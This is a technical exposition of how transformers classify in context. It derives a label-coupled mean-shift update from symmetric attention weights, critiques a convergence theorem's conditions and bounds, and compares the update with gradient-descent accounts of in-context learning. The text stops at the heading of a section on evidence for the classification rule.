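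The trained matrices are even simpler than symmetry requires. Lutz and colleagues sorted the entries of each matrix into four groups: the diagonal of the feature block, the diagonal of the label block, the remaining entries of the label block, and all other entries, which are close to zero. When they replaced every entry with its group's value, the network kept its accuracy. Symmetry would have allowed nonzero values between features and labels and off the diagonal of the feature block, so training must have removed these.

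The task probably explains this. An equal value throughout the feature block would make the score depend on the sum of each token's features, which singles out the direction that points equally along all the axes. No direction is special when the inputs are Gaussian and the class directions are uniformly random. The blocks between features and labels would also depend on such sums, and a one-hot label sums to 1 whatever its class.

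The last simplification concerns the label block. Its off-diagonal value is consistently about $-1/K$ times the coefficient of the identity, so Lutz and colleagues fix it at exactly that ratio. Both matrices then have the form

$$S \approx \begin{pmatrix} \alpha I_d & 0 \\ 0 & \gamma C \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U \approx \begin{pmatrix} \alpha' I_d & 0 \\ 0 & \gamma' C \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = I_K - \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

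The matrix $C$ is called the centring matrix because it subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each of them. With three classes, it turns the label $(0,1,0)$ into $(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13)$. Each of the five layers now has four scalars, so the network's 1,000 numbers have been reduced to 20.

Centring doesn't change the predictions if every example has a label. The entries of each example's label state add up to the same total, which starts at 1. Without centring, all the scores of a given token would shift by the same amount, and the softmax would cancel the shift. The query's class scores would also shift equally, leaving the predicted probabilities unchanged. This probably explains why the ratio comes out at $-1/K$. The loss doesn't depend on the component that all classes share, so training leaves that component of the weights near its small starting value, and a label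 block without it is a multiple of $C$. Centring does matter when some context examples lack labels, because the entries of their label states sum to 0 instead of 1.

Random permutations are not always necessary to obtain such a pattern. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with linear attention to fill in a missing block of a matrix, which holds the query's numerical labels. After ordinary training, the products of the weight matrices were nearly diagonal, with three scalars per layer. In the extracted rule, unlike the one for classification, labels did not affect the attention weights, and each layer subtracted a weighted sum from the features instead of adding one. The subtraction shrinks the data most in the directions where they are most spread out, which evens out the spread.

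The block form therefore covers a family of procedures, and the scalars determine which one a network carries out. In a one-layer network, their signs determine whether the procedure is selection or elimination. Lutz and colleagues focus on positive scalars when they analyse how the update behaves.

### Substituting the weights into attention

The derivation only requires putting the block matrices into the attention formula. Write $\bar{y} = Cy$ for a centred label state. The score between token $j$ and context example $i$ splits into a feature part and a label part:

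$$s_{ji} = z_j^\top S z_i = \begin{pmatrix} x_j^\top & y_j^\top \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \alpha I_d & 0 \\ 0 & \gamma C \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ y_i \end{pmatrix} = \alpha\, x_j^\top x_i + \gamma\, y_j^\top C\, y_i .$$

Centring a vector twice has the same effect as centring it once, so $C = C^\top C$, and the label part equals $\gamma\,\bar{y}_j^\top \bar{y}_i$. The softmax then gives the attention weights

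$$a_{ji} = \frac{\exp\!\big(\alpha\, x_j^\top x_i + \gamma\, \bar{y}_j^\top \bar{y}_i\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\!\big(\alpha\, x_j^\top x_m + \gamma\, \bar{y}_j^\top \bar{y}_m\big)} .$$

The update matrix acts on each example as

$$U z_i = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha' x_i \\ \gamma' \bar{y}_i \end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging these vectors with the attention weights and adding the result to the old token gives two lines, one for features and one for label states:

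$$x_j \;\leftarrow\; x_j + \alpha' \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ji}\, x_i ,$$

$$y_j \;\leftarrow\; y_j + \gamma' \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ji}\, \bar{y}_i .$$

In this coupled update, both lines use the same attention weights, which depend on the features and the label states, so a change in either affects the other at the next layer. Every token, including the query, follows the same rule.

The query's label state is zero at the first layer, so the label part of its scores vanishes and its weights depend on features alone. Its class scores after one layer are

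$$y_q = \gamma' \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\alpha x_q^\top x_i}}{\sum_m e^{\alpha x_q^\top x_m}}\; \bar{y}_i ,$$

which is the similarity-weighted vote of the one-layer network, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and $\gamma'$ in place of $c_\eta$. Centring the labels doesn't change the winner. The coupled update thus contains the single vote as a special case and differs from it only when there is a second layer.

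### What the four scalars control

The scalars $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the attention weights. For two context examples $i$ and $m$, the ratio of the weights that token $j$ gives them is

$$\frac{a_{ji}}{a_{jm}} = \exp\!\big(\alpha\, x_j^\top(x_i - x_m) + \gamma\, \bar{y}_j^\top(\bar{y}_i - \bar{y}_m)\big).$$

For one-hot labels, $\bar{y}_j^\top \bar{y}_i$ is $1 - 1/K$ if the two examples share a class and $-1/K$ if they don't. These values differ by 1 for any number of classes, so at the first layer a shared label multiplies an example's relative weight by $e^\gamma$, which is about 148 when $\gamma = 5$. Raising $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together concentrates attention on fewer examples, and changing their ratio shifts the balance between feature similarity and label agreement. Lutz and colleagues prove their main results about class separation for the label-driven regime, where $\gamma$ is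 much larger than $\alpha$.

The scalars $\alpha'$ and $\gamma'$ are step sizes. The first sets how far the features move at each layer, and the second sets how quickly the class scores build up.

Some of the scalars do not affect the prediction. In a one-layer network, only $\alpha$ and $\gamma'$ affect it, because nothing uses the new features or the examples' new label states. In a deeper network, the last layer's feature step has no effect because no later layer uses its result. The five-layer network therefore has 19 scalars that can affect its predictions.

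Each of the five layers has its own values, so a trained network can, for example, take large feature steps early and small ones late. Lutz and colleagues nevertheless use the same values at every layer in their theory and simulations, which makes the behaviour easier to analyse. One of their simulations uses $(\alpha, \gamma, \alpha', \gamma') = (1, 5, 0.08, 0.1)$, which they chose as an illustration and did not take from a trained network.

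### One layer by hand

A prompt with two examples can illustrate the update. The first example is at $x_1 = (1,0)$ in class A, with label $(1,0)$. The second is at $x_2 = (0,1)$ in class B, with label $(0,1)$. The query is at $(0.8, 0.6)$, somewhat closer to the A example, and its label state is $(0,0)$. The scalars are the same as in the simulation.

The centred labels are $(0.5, -0.5)$ for A and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ for B. Their inner product is 0.5 within a class and $-0.5$ between classes. The A example then has these scores:

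$$s_{11} = 1 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot 0.5 = 3.5, \qquad s_{12} = 1 \cdot 0 + 5 \cdot (-0.5) = -2.5 .$$

The difference is 6, so the A example gives itself a weight of $1/(1+e^{-6}) \approx 0.998$. Most of that difference comes from the labels. With features alone, the difference would be 1 and the weight only 0.73, so the B example would have more than a quarter of the influence on the A example.

For the query, only the features count:

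$$s_{q1} = 0.8, \qquad s_{q2} = 0.6, \qquad a_{q1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.550 .$$

Its new features are

$$(0.8,\, 0.6) + 0.08 \cdot (0.550,\, 0.450) \approx (0.844,\, 0.636),$$

and its new label state is

$$0.1 \cdot \big[\,0.550 \cdot (0.5, -0.5) + 0.450 \cdot (-0.5, 0.5)\,\big] \approx (0.005,\, -0.005).$$

The table shows all three tokens after the layer.

| Token | Weight on A example | Weight on B example | New features | New label state |
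|---|---|---|---|---|
| A example | 0.998 | 0.002 | (1.080, 0.000) | (1.050, −0.050) |
| B example | 0.002 | 0.998 | (0.000, 1.080) | (−0.050, 1.050) |
| Query | 0.550 | 0.450 | (0.844, 0.636) | (0.005, −0.005) |

Class A now leads by about 0.01, so its predicted probability is just over 50%. A trained one-layer network would need a much larger $\gamma'$ to give a useful answer. Dragutinović and colleagues, for example, measured a value of about 7 for the corresponding constant in their task.

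The query's feature vector is about 6% longer but has hardly changed direction. It has turned roughly 0.1 degrees towards B, because the average it receives, $(0.550, 0.450)$, lies closer to the diagonal than the query does. In their plain-language summary, Lutz and colleagues describe each layer as moving the query closer to the right class group, but with these scalars that isn't yet true of its features at the first layer.

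The labels start to affect the result at the second layer, where the query has a small label lead, which $\gamma$ multiplies by 5. This lead and the longer feature vectors raise the query's weight on the A example from 0.55 to 0.57. At the third layer the weight is about 0.60, which is enough for the average to pull the query's direction towards A.

### Differences from classical mean shift

Lutz and colleagues called the procedure "label-aware mean-shift" in an earlier abstract, titled *Symmetry Reveals the In-Context Classifier*. In the final abstract they replaced that phrase with "geometry-driven algorithmic motif", although the main text still uses the name coupled mean-shift. The more cautious wording seems right, since the procedure has a similar core to mean-shift but differs from it in several ways.

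*FLSL* (2023), which concerns learning from images without labels, already treats ordinary self-attention as a generalised mean shift, so the similarity is not specific to classification. The coupled update adds the label part of the score. In classical mean shift, two nearby examples attract each other even if they belong to different classes. In the coupled update with a large $\gamma$, they have almost no effect on each other, while two distant examples from the same class can still attract each other. This matters for a task without a margin, where many examples have close neighbours across a class boundary and the classes can't be identified from density alone.

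The second difference comes from the residual connection, which adds to the old position instead of replacing it. Write $m_j$ for the average that token $j$ receives. The feature update can then be split into two operations:

$$x_j + \alpha' m_j = (1+\alpha')\big[(1-\eta)\,x_j + \eta\, m_j\big], \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha'}{1+\alpha'} .$$

The term in square brackets is a mean-shift step of adjustable size $\eta$, the same step that Carreira-Perpiñán describes for blurring. Ordinary mean shift has $\eta = 1$, but Carreira-Perpiñán found that clustering was fastest at about 1.25, which moves points slightly past the average. With $\alpha' = 0.08$, the coupled update has an $\eta$ of only 0.074. In the worked example, a full mean-shift step with the same attention weights would have moved the query to $(0.550, 0.450)$.

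The factor $1+\alpha'$ then stretches all the features, here by 8%, which scales up their inner products by about 17%. For a constant $\alpha$, attention therefore becomes more selective with depth, as if the bandwidth were shrinking. The coupled update can thus pull the members of a class together relative to the distance between classes, without drawing all the data into one point. In classical blurring, the data contract while the bandwidth stays fixed, so the bandwidth grows relative to the data, which is why, as Carreira-Perpiñán explains, clusters collapse so quickly.

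The coupled update also measures similarity by inner products instead of distances. The Gaussian inputs vary in length, so longer examples that point in roughly the same direction as the query get more weight. This may suit the task, because the class depends only on an input's direction, and longer inputs tend to lie further from the class boundaries.

The query moves without affecting the examples, like the copies that move over a fixed dataset in one standard version of mean shift. The examples also move, as they do in the other version, blurring mean shift. Neither version combines the two. Carreira-Perpiñán notes that to handle a new point, blurring must be rerun on the whole dataset with that point included. The mask avoids this because it keeps the query from affecting the examples.

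## What repeated label-aware averaging does to the examples and the query

When label agreement dominates the attention weights, context examples average almost only with others of the same class. Lutz and colleagues prove that in this label-driven regime the classes move apart, and that a query close enough to its own class ends up with the right label. However, part of the growth in these proofs is only a change of scale, and the query result requires conditions that the trained task almost never meets.

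### Each class averages with itself

Take two context examples $j$ and $k$ from different classes. At the first layer, their score is lower by $\gamma$ than it would be with a shared label, so

$$a_{jk} \;\le\; e^{-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\exp(\alpha\, x_j^\top x_k)}{\sum_{i \in S(j)} \exp(\alpha\, x_j^\top x_i)},$$

where $S(j)$ is the set of examples in $j$'s class. With $\gamma = 5$, the first factor is about 0.007. If all features were equally similar, an example in a prompt with 64 examples and three equal classes would give the other two classes only 1.4% of its attention in total.

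The label states also grow by a factor of $1+\gamma'$ per layer. With $\gamma' = 0.1$, this raises the exponent from 5 at the first layer to about 10.7 at the fifth. But the features grow too, and if $\gamma$ is moderate, an example from another class with a long feature vector can outweigh the labels. In the proofs, $\gamma/\alpha$ goes to infinity, which avoids this problem by removing attention between classes.

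In that limit, no example can leave its class region, the set of inputs that align better with its class direction than with any other. Each layer adds to each example an average of examples from the same class, and adding or averaging points in this region always gives another point in it.

The class centroids $\mu_c$, the averages of each class's features, therefore move apart. Lutz and colleagues measure this with

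$$\mathcal{M} = \sum_{c}\sum_{c' \neq c} (w_c - w_{c'})^\top(\mu_c - \mu_{c'}) .$$

They don't use the distance between centroids, because two centroids can also move apart parallel to the boundary between their classes. $\mathcal{M}$ increases at every layer because each centroid gains an average of points from its own region. This result doesn't require a gap between the classes, so it applies to the kind of data in the trained task.

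### Clustering or only growth?

$\mathcal{M}$ can also increase without any clustering. If each example attended only to itself, every feature vector would grow by a factor of $1+\alpha'$, and so would $\mathcal{M}$, but the data would keep the same shape. A better test compares the spread within a class with the distance between centroids.

The calculation is easy if every example gives equal weight to all its classmates, itself included. Each example then receives its class centroid, and

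$$\mu \leftarrow (1+\alpha')\,\mu, \qquad x_i - \mu \;\leftarrow\; (x_i + \alpha'\mu) - (1+\alpha')\mu = x_i - \mu .$$

Under equal weights, the update clusters the examples, but slowly. Each layer multiplies the distance between the centroids by $1+\alpha'$ and leaves the examples' deviations from their centroids unchanged. With $\alpha' = 0.08$, the spread relative to that distance falls to $1.08^{-5} \approx 0.68$ of its original value after five layers and to half after about nine.

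Equal weights require $\alpha$ to be close to zero. For larger values, Castin, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers*, provide a useful formula. If the tokens form a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, softmax attention gives a token at $x$ the average $\mu + \alpha\Sigma x$. Applied to a single class, the feature update becomes

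$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + \alpha'(\mu + \alpha\Sigma x).$$

Along a principal direction of the cloud with variance $\sigma^2$, each layer multiplies the centroid by $1+\alpha'+\alpha'\alpha\sigma^2$ and the deviations from it by $1+\alpha'\alpha\sigma^2$. For $\alpha = 1$ and an initial variance of 1, the relative spread after five layers is 0.71, only slightly larger than with equal weights. Where the variance is large, the two factors are nearly equal, so the examples cluster little.

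The formula assumes an unlimited number of examples per class, but the trained task has about 21. With so few, an example's attention to itself can matter a great deal. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes a threshold of $\log n/(1-\rho)$ for the attention scale $\beta$, given $n$ tokens of length one whose pairwise inner products all equal $\rho$. In long prompts, attention spreads almost evenly when $\beta$ is below this threshold, and each token attends mostly to itself when $\beta$ is above it.

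For 21 examples and $\rho = 0.2$, the threshold is about 3.8. Inputs of length one with $\alpha = 1$ are well below it. But a Gaussian input with seven features has a typical squared length of 7, so $\alpha = 1$ acts like a scale of 7. At the first layer, about 93% of an example's attention within its class then goes to itself. This share rises as the features grow, so after five layers the relative spread is still about 0.99. Real inner products vary, which gives the other examples in the class a larger share, but the contrast with 0.68 is large. How much the examples cluster therefore depends on $\alpha$ relative to the length of the inputs, and the theorem about $\mathcal{M}$ does not cover this dependence.

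### Clustering without labels

Mathematicians had already studied repeated attention, without labels, as a system of interacting particles. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) analyses an update that matches the coupled update within a single class, with $\alpha'$ as the time step. The paper divides out the common growth, as in the split of the feature update into a mean-shift step and a stretch. The rescaled tokens never leave the region they span, and this region shrinks.

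The theorem for this case covers the limit of infinitely many layers, where each rescaled token converges either to the origin or to the boundary of a convex polytope, a many-sided solid whose shape depends on the tokens' starting positions. In simulations, the tokens almost always go to the corners, and there are usually far fewer corners than tokens. A class could therefore split into several groups over many layers instead of collapsing into a single prototype.

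But five layers with $\alpha' = 0.08$ cover only 0.4 units of time. In one of the paper's three-dimensional examples, the polytope emerges sometime before time 5, which corresponds to about 62 layers. The limit may therefore be of little use for understanding a five-layer network.

Normalisation changes the outcome. Rigollet keeps all tokens at length one, which idealises the rescaling in real transformers, and lets the layers become infinitely thin. Attention is then exactly a continuous version of blurring mean shift. In three or more dimensions, the tokens end up at a single point from almost every starting position. Before that, they can form several tight groups that last for a time exponential in $\beta$.

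In a simplified symmetric model, the tokens come together exponentially fast if normalisation follows attention, but only at a rate of $1/t^2$ if it comes before attention, as it does in many language models.

If all tokens converge to a single point, that point contains no information about classes. In the label-driven limit, however, each class is a separate system, so Rigollet's theorem would apply to each one, and the tokens in each class would converge to their own point.

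More recent work finds other final states, which also come from geometry alone. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds that broad attention erases the differences between tokens, while sharper attention leaves many small clusters. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) shows that tokens can settle at one of two opposite points under the causal mask of language models.

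### The query follows features first and labels later

Let $y_{q,c}$ be the query's score for class $c$ after $t$ layers. In the label-driven limit, the share of the query's attention that goes to class $c$ is proportional to

$$\exp\big(\gamma(1+\gamma')^t\, y_{q,c}\big)\sum_{i \in S_c}\exp(\alpha\, x_q^\top x_i),$$

where $S_c$ contains the examples of class $c$. At $t = 0$, the query's label state is zero, so the first factor is 1 for every class and only the features count. Later, any lead in the class scores gives the leading class more attention, which in turn increases the lead.

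The earlier prompt with an A example at $(1,0)$, a B example at $(0,1)$ and a query at $(0.8, 0.6)$ shows when the labels become the main influence, using the same scalars as before, $(\alpha, \gamma, \alpha', \gamma') = (1, 5, 0.08, 0.1)$. The middle columns of the table give the two parts of the difference between the query's scores for the A and B examples, ignoring the tiny amount of attention between the examples.

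| Layer | Feature part | Label part | Query's weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 2.42 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 4.23 | 0.99 |

The label part overtakes the feature part at the fourth layer. The query's direction changes much more slowly. It starts about 37 degrees from the A example and is 35 degrees away after five layers and 29 degrees away after eight.

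The same feedback can reinforce a mistake. In the earlier four-example prompt, the first vote wrongly favored B by 0.65 to 0.35 at $\alpha = 1$. With the scalars above, B's share rises to about 0.68 at the second layer and keeps growing.

Feature similarity is essential at the start. With $\alpha = 0$, every context example has the same attention weight, so the query is updated with their overall average. If the classes are balanced and their centroids cancel out, this average is zero and the query doesn't move, as in a simulation by Lutz and colleagues. If the average isn't zero, all queries move by the same amount. A query's features never affect the attention weights at any layer, so all queries get the same class scores.

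### The theorem about the query

The main theorem of Lutz and colleagues gives conditions under which the feature phase starts the query off correctly. It uses two margins. The query margin $\Delta_0$ is the query's smallest inner product with an example of its own class, minus its largest with any other example. The training margin $\Gamma_0$ is the smallest inner product between two examples of the query's class, minus the largest between an example of that class and one outside it. The smaller of the two margins is $\widetilde\Delta_0$. The theorem and its proof assume that:

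- the context examples follow the label-driven limit, with no attention between classes;
- the four scalars are positive and the same at every layer, and $\alpha' < 1$;
- all classes have the same number of examples;
- the query and all examples have length at most 1;
- both margins are positive;
- no wrong class starts with a higher score than the right one, which is true because all the query's scores start at zero;
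- $\alpha\Delta_0 > \log K + \log(1 + 2/\widetilde\Delta_0)$.

The query margin after $t$ layers is then at least $(1+\alpha')^t\Delta_0$, and the right class's lead in the scores grows at every layer. The proof is by induction. A positive query margin $\Delta_t$ after $t$ layers limits attention to the wrong classes to at most $K e^{-\alpha\Delta_t}$. The last condition makes this share small enough that the right class raises the margin more than the others can lower it. The margin therefore grows, which further reduces attention to the wrong classes.

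The guaranteed growth is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't require the query to move. If the query stayed in place and each example grew by a factor of $1+\alpha'$, all the inner products, and hence the margin, would grow at exactly the guaranteed rate. An intermediate step of the proof includes an extra term for the query's movement towards its class, but the final bound drops it.

The conditions also imply that the right class already wins the vote at the first layer, because neither margin can exceed 2 and the last condition therefore keeps the misdirected share there below one half. The theorem shows that later layers preserve and strengthen a correct vote. It does not explain how extra layers could correct a wrong one, although accuracy rose with depth in the trained networks.

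### How often the conditions hold

In the trained task, an input's class depends only on the differences between the three class directions, which span two of the seven dimensions. The other five dimensions don't affect the class, but they still contribute to every inner product. For two independent Gaussian inputs, this contribution has a standard deviation of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$.

The training margin is positive only if every inner product between two examples in the query's class exceeds every inner product between one of those examples and an example from another class. With 21 examples in the class and 43 outside it, each of 210 values must exceed each of 903 others, which makes about 190,000 comparisons. The random contributions alone make this extremely unlikely. Even without them, two examples of the same class near opposite edges of their region would usually be less similar than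 two neighbours on either side of a boundary. Lutz and colleagues state the separation conditions, but the theorem applies to well-separated clusters and almost never to the task that their networks learned.

The inequality is a further restriction. With $\alpha = 1$, as in the simulations, the query margin, which can be at most 2, must exceed about 1.53 for two classes and about 1.84 for three. Three tight clusters of unit-length vectors, pointing 120 degrees apart, have a margin of only 1.5 and so don't satisfy the inequality. With four or more classes, no arrangement does.

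These figures depend on the limit on length. Dividing all features by $B$ and multiplying $\alpha$ by $B^2$ leaves the attention weights unchanged, so for inputs of length up to $B$ the condition becomes

$$\alpha\Delta_0 > \log K + \log\!\big(1 + 2B^2/\widetilde\Delta_0\big).$$

The three clusters would satisfy the condition if their vectors were about 14% longer. Whether $\alpha = 1$ is large enough therefore depends on the scale of the data, though the limit on length obscures this.

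Lutz and colleagues point out that a large enough $\alpha$ satisfies the inequality for any positive margins. In the two-example prompt, where the query margin is 0.2, $\alpha$ would have to be above 15. The label-driven regime would then need a much larger $\gamma$, and a large $\alpha$ also makes examples attend mostly to themselves. Yet the query in that prompt reached the right class with $\alpha = 1$, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

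The main text also gives a specific bound for the label margin, the right class's lead in the query's scores. After a burn-in period, the lead is supposed to be at least $(1+\gamma')^t/2$. This cannot be right for early layers. The query starts with zero scores, and each layer can add at most $\gamma'$ times the current size of the examples' labels, so

$$\text{lead after } t \text{ layers} \;\le\; \gamma'\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}(1+\gamma')^s = (1+\gamma')^t - 1 .$$

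With $\gamma' = 0.1$, the lead after five layers is at most 0.61, but the stated lower bound is 0.81. The burn-in period does not rule this case out, because it can be zero layers if $\alpha\Delta_0$ is large. The appendix ends with a stronger lower bound of $(1+\gamma')^t$, which the lead can never reach. In several lines, it also uses $\alpha'$ instead of $\gamma'$ for the label step.

The argument in the proof does support a slightly weaker result. If the burn-in lasts $t_0$ layers, the lead is at least

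$$\tfrac12\big[(1+\gamma')^t - (1+\gamma')^{t_0}\big].$$

The lead still grows exponentially in the long run, but the difference matters over five layers. A lead of 0.61 over both other classes gives the correct class a predicted probability of only 48%, so a confident five-layer classifier needs a larger $\gamma'$ than the simulations use.

### Simulations in two dimensions

Lutz and colleagues also ran the extracted update on four kinds of two-dimensional data. It separated two elongated Gaussian clouds on opposite sides of the origin, the case closest to the theorem. It also separated Voronoi cells, where each point belongs to the nearest of several random centres. The proof about class regions does not cover these cells, because a point that moves away from the origin can cross into another cell. But examples keep their labels even if they cross, and those with the same label still attract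 one another.

Concentric rings also separated, which surprised Lutz and colleagues. A likely explanation is that outer rings grow faster, since the centroids all lie at the common centre and cannot account for the separation. On an evenly filled ring, the average an example receives points straight outwards. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha' = 0.08$, a ring of radius 1 grows by 3.6% at the first layer and a ring of radius 2 by 6.9%, so the gap between them widens even after correcting for overall growth.

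But classifying a query is harder than separating the labelled rings. For a query on the inner ring, the average of $\exp(\alpha\, x_q^\top x_i)$ is about 1.27 over the inner ring and 2.28 over the outer one. If both rings have equally many examples, the outer ring gets 64% of the first vote, and the label feedback then reinforces the error. Because inner products grow in magnitude with vector length, a model with these constant positive scalars would assign every query away from the centre to the outer class.

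Lutz and colleagues found no scalars that reliably separated two intertwined spirals, which they attribute to the tangled geometry and the nearly identical centroids. The rings also share a centroid, so the geometry is probably the main problem. In the simulation's coordinates, the spirals reach a radius of about 12.6, so inner products can reach 158. A shared label adds only 5 to the score at $\gamma = 5$, so the features easily outweigh the labels. A much larger $\gamma$ would keep the two classes from averaging with each other, but the query would still have to start from features alone. Its first label estimate would come mostly from the outermost arm in its direction, whereas the correct class alternates between the arms as the distance from the centre increases.

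## The gradient-descent account: averaging errors instead of labels

At every step, gradient descent compares each context example's label with the current prediction for that example and averages the errors, so an example loses influence once the prediction for it is right. The coupled update does not make this comparison. The first errors are the labels themselves, so the two accounts differ only from the second layer on.

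### Residuals in linear regression

The account comes from regression, where the labels are numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that changing the labels has the same effect on the squared error as changing a model's weights:

$$\|(W+\Delta W)x_i - y_i\|^2 = \|W x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)\|^2 .$$

A linear attention layer can make this change to every token at once. Starting from $W = 0$, it computes

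$$y_j \;\leftarrow\; y_j - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i^\top x_j)\, y_i .$$

The subtracted term is the prediction for token $j$ after one gradient step, so each example's label slot now holds its remaining error, or residual. A second layer with the same weights averages these residuals. This gives exactly the second gradient step, and each further layer adds another. The query's slot starts at zero and ends up holding the negative of the prediction, so an output matrix has to reverse the sign.

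This rule differs from label averaging by little more than the minus sign. Suppose the prompt has one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, the query also has $x = 1$, and the step size is 0.5. Over three layers, the residual falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the prediction rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. With a plus sign, the example's label state would grow to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375, and the query's would reach 0.5, 1.25 and 2.375, far past the correct value of 1, so the rule would be useless for regression. In classification, overshooting only makes the model more confident, as long as the right class has the largest score. Averaging errors may therefore suit regression even if networks average labels in classification.

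Regression experiments strongly support the gradient-descent account for a single layer of linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions. It reached the same loss as one gradient step and produced almost the same linear model. Weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones also gave the same loss. In parallel, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) proposed a different construction in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, which needs several layers with MLPs to perform one gradient step. Their trained transformers performed like models fitted by gradient descent, but von Oswald and colleagues say it is unclear whether training finds that construction.

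### Trained networks also change the features

Deeper linear transformers beat plain gradient descent because they also transform the features between steps. Gradient descent is slow when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. If the largest singular value of the data matrix is 1 and the smallest is 0.1, with a step size suited to the largest, each step removes only 1% of the error in the direction of the smallest, so halving that error takes about 69 steps.

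In their 2025 study of linear transformers, Lutz and colleagues extracted a rule that deals with this. Let the columns of $A$ and $B$ hold the features and labels of the context examples, and let $C$ and $D$ hold the same for the queries, with $D$ initially zero. Each layer computes

$$A \leftarrow A - \eta_1\rho\, AA^\top A, \qquad B \leftarrow B - \eta_1\rho\, BA^\top A,$$

$$C \leftarrow C - \eta_2\rho\, AA^\top C, \qquad D \leftarrow D - \eta_2\rho\, BA^\top C,$$

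where $\rho$ is one over the square of $A$'s largest singular value. As in the earlier construction, $D$ accumulates minus the prediction. Meanwhile $C$ loses the part of the query that the prediction has already accounted for, so the corrections fade as it approaches zero.

With $\eta_1 = 1/3$, the update to $A$ reduces a ratio of 10 between the largest and smallest singular values to 6.7 after one layer and to below 1.04 after seven. Lutz and colleagues prove that the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of this ratio, while for plain gradient descent it grows with the square. Their proof uses $\eta_1 = 1/3$ and $\eta_2 = 1$. The trained values were about 1 and 1.9, relative to the largest singular value typical of a training batch, so the theorem covers the form of the update rule but not the trained constants.

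The same rule appeared with unrestricted attention, with attention limited to five dimensions, and with the data divided among several machines. In all three settings, the extracted algorithm reproduced the network's activations layer by layer, with a mean squared difference of at most about 0.0005. Lutz and colleagues named the algorithm EAGLE.

Von Oswald and colleagues had already found this rule for single-number labels and interpreted it as gradient descent with preconditioning, a rescaling of the data that speeds up convergence. Lutz and colleagues object that nothing in training refers to a parameter matrix $W$, and that the rescaling continues in every layer instead of preceding the descent. They also show that, with suitable constants, the update to $A$ is exactly the Newton–Schulz iteration, a classical method for inverting matrices. But their appendix gives an equivalent version,

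$$W \leftarrow W - \eta_2\rho\,(WA - B)A^\top ,$$

with the same predictions. This is a gradient step on the squared error for the current, rescaled data. The new name draws attention to what happens to the features, but the predictions still follow the errors.

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) also describes each layer as maintaining a linear regression model and updating it by a complex form of preconditioned gradient descent with something like momentum. When the noise level was unknown, the trained networks adjusted their step sizes to the noise and outperformed standard baselines. The analysis mostly covers diagonal attention matrices. The error-correction account has considerable support for regression with linear attention, though plain gradient descent is too simple a description.

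### From numbers to classes

*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions in Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2024) extends the account to non-linear functions by replacing the inner product with a kernel. The predictions are still numbers, so a stack of self-attention layers can subtract them from the labels directly.

In classification, the error on an example is its label minus its predicted probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of the class scores. Self-attention can average the scores, but its value matrix is linear, so it can't turn them into probabilities.

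Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2025), in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, solve this problem exactly. They give each class $c$ a learned vector $w_c$, called its embedding, and model the class probabilities as

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top f(x))}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}^\top f(x))}, \qquad f(x) = M\psi(x).$$

Here $\psi$ is a fixed transformation of the features and $M$ is the matrix to fit to the prompt. For an example of class $c_i$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $f(x_i)$ is

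$$e_i = w_{c_i} - \sum_{c} p_c(x_i)\, w_c ,$$

the embedding of the true class minus the average embedding under the current prediction. One step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy therefore adds $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i e_i\,\psi(x_i)^\top$ to $M$. Multiplying by $\psi(x_j)$ and writing $\kappa(x_i,x_j) = \psi(x_i)^\top\psi(x_j)$ gives

$$f(x_j) \;\leftarrow\; f(x_j) + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(x_i, x_j)\, e_i .$$

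With one-hot embeddings, $e_i$ is the label minus the predicted probabilities, so each layer adds a similarity-weighted sum of errors. At the start, these errors are the centred labels, which the coupled update also averages at its first layer.

To run this rule for several steps, each token stores its features, the embedding of its label, the average embedding under its current prediction, and its value of $f$. One block of the network then works as follows:

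1. A self-attention head compares features, averages the errors and adds the result to $f$.
2. Another head, which makes each token attend only to itself, erases the old average embedding.
3. A cross-attention layer, in which the tokens attend to the class embeddings instead of to one another, computes the new average embedding.

The cross-attention step is exact because its softmax over the classes is the formula for the predicted probabilities. *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (Fan, Rosu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an MLP to approximate the average embedding. An ordinary transformer block, which has self-attention and an MLP, could therefore carry out the rule at least approximately.

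### Evidence for the classification rule

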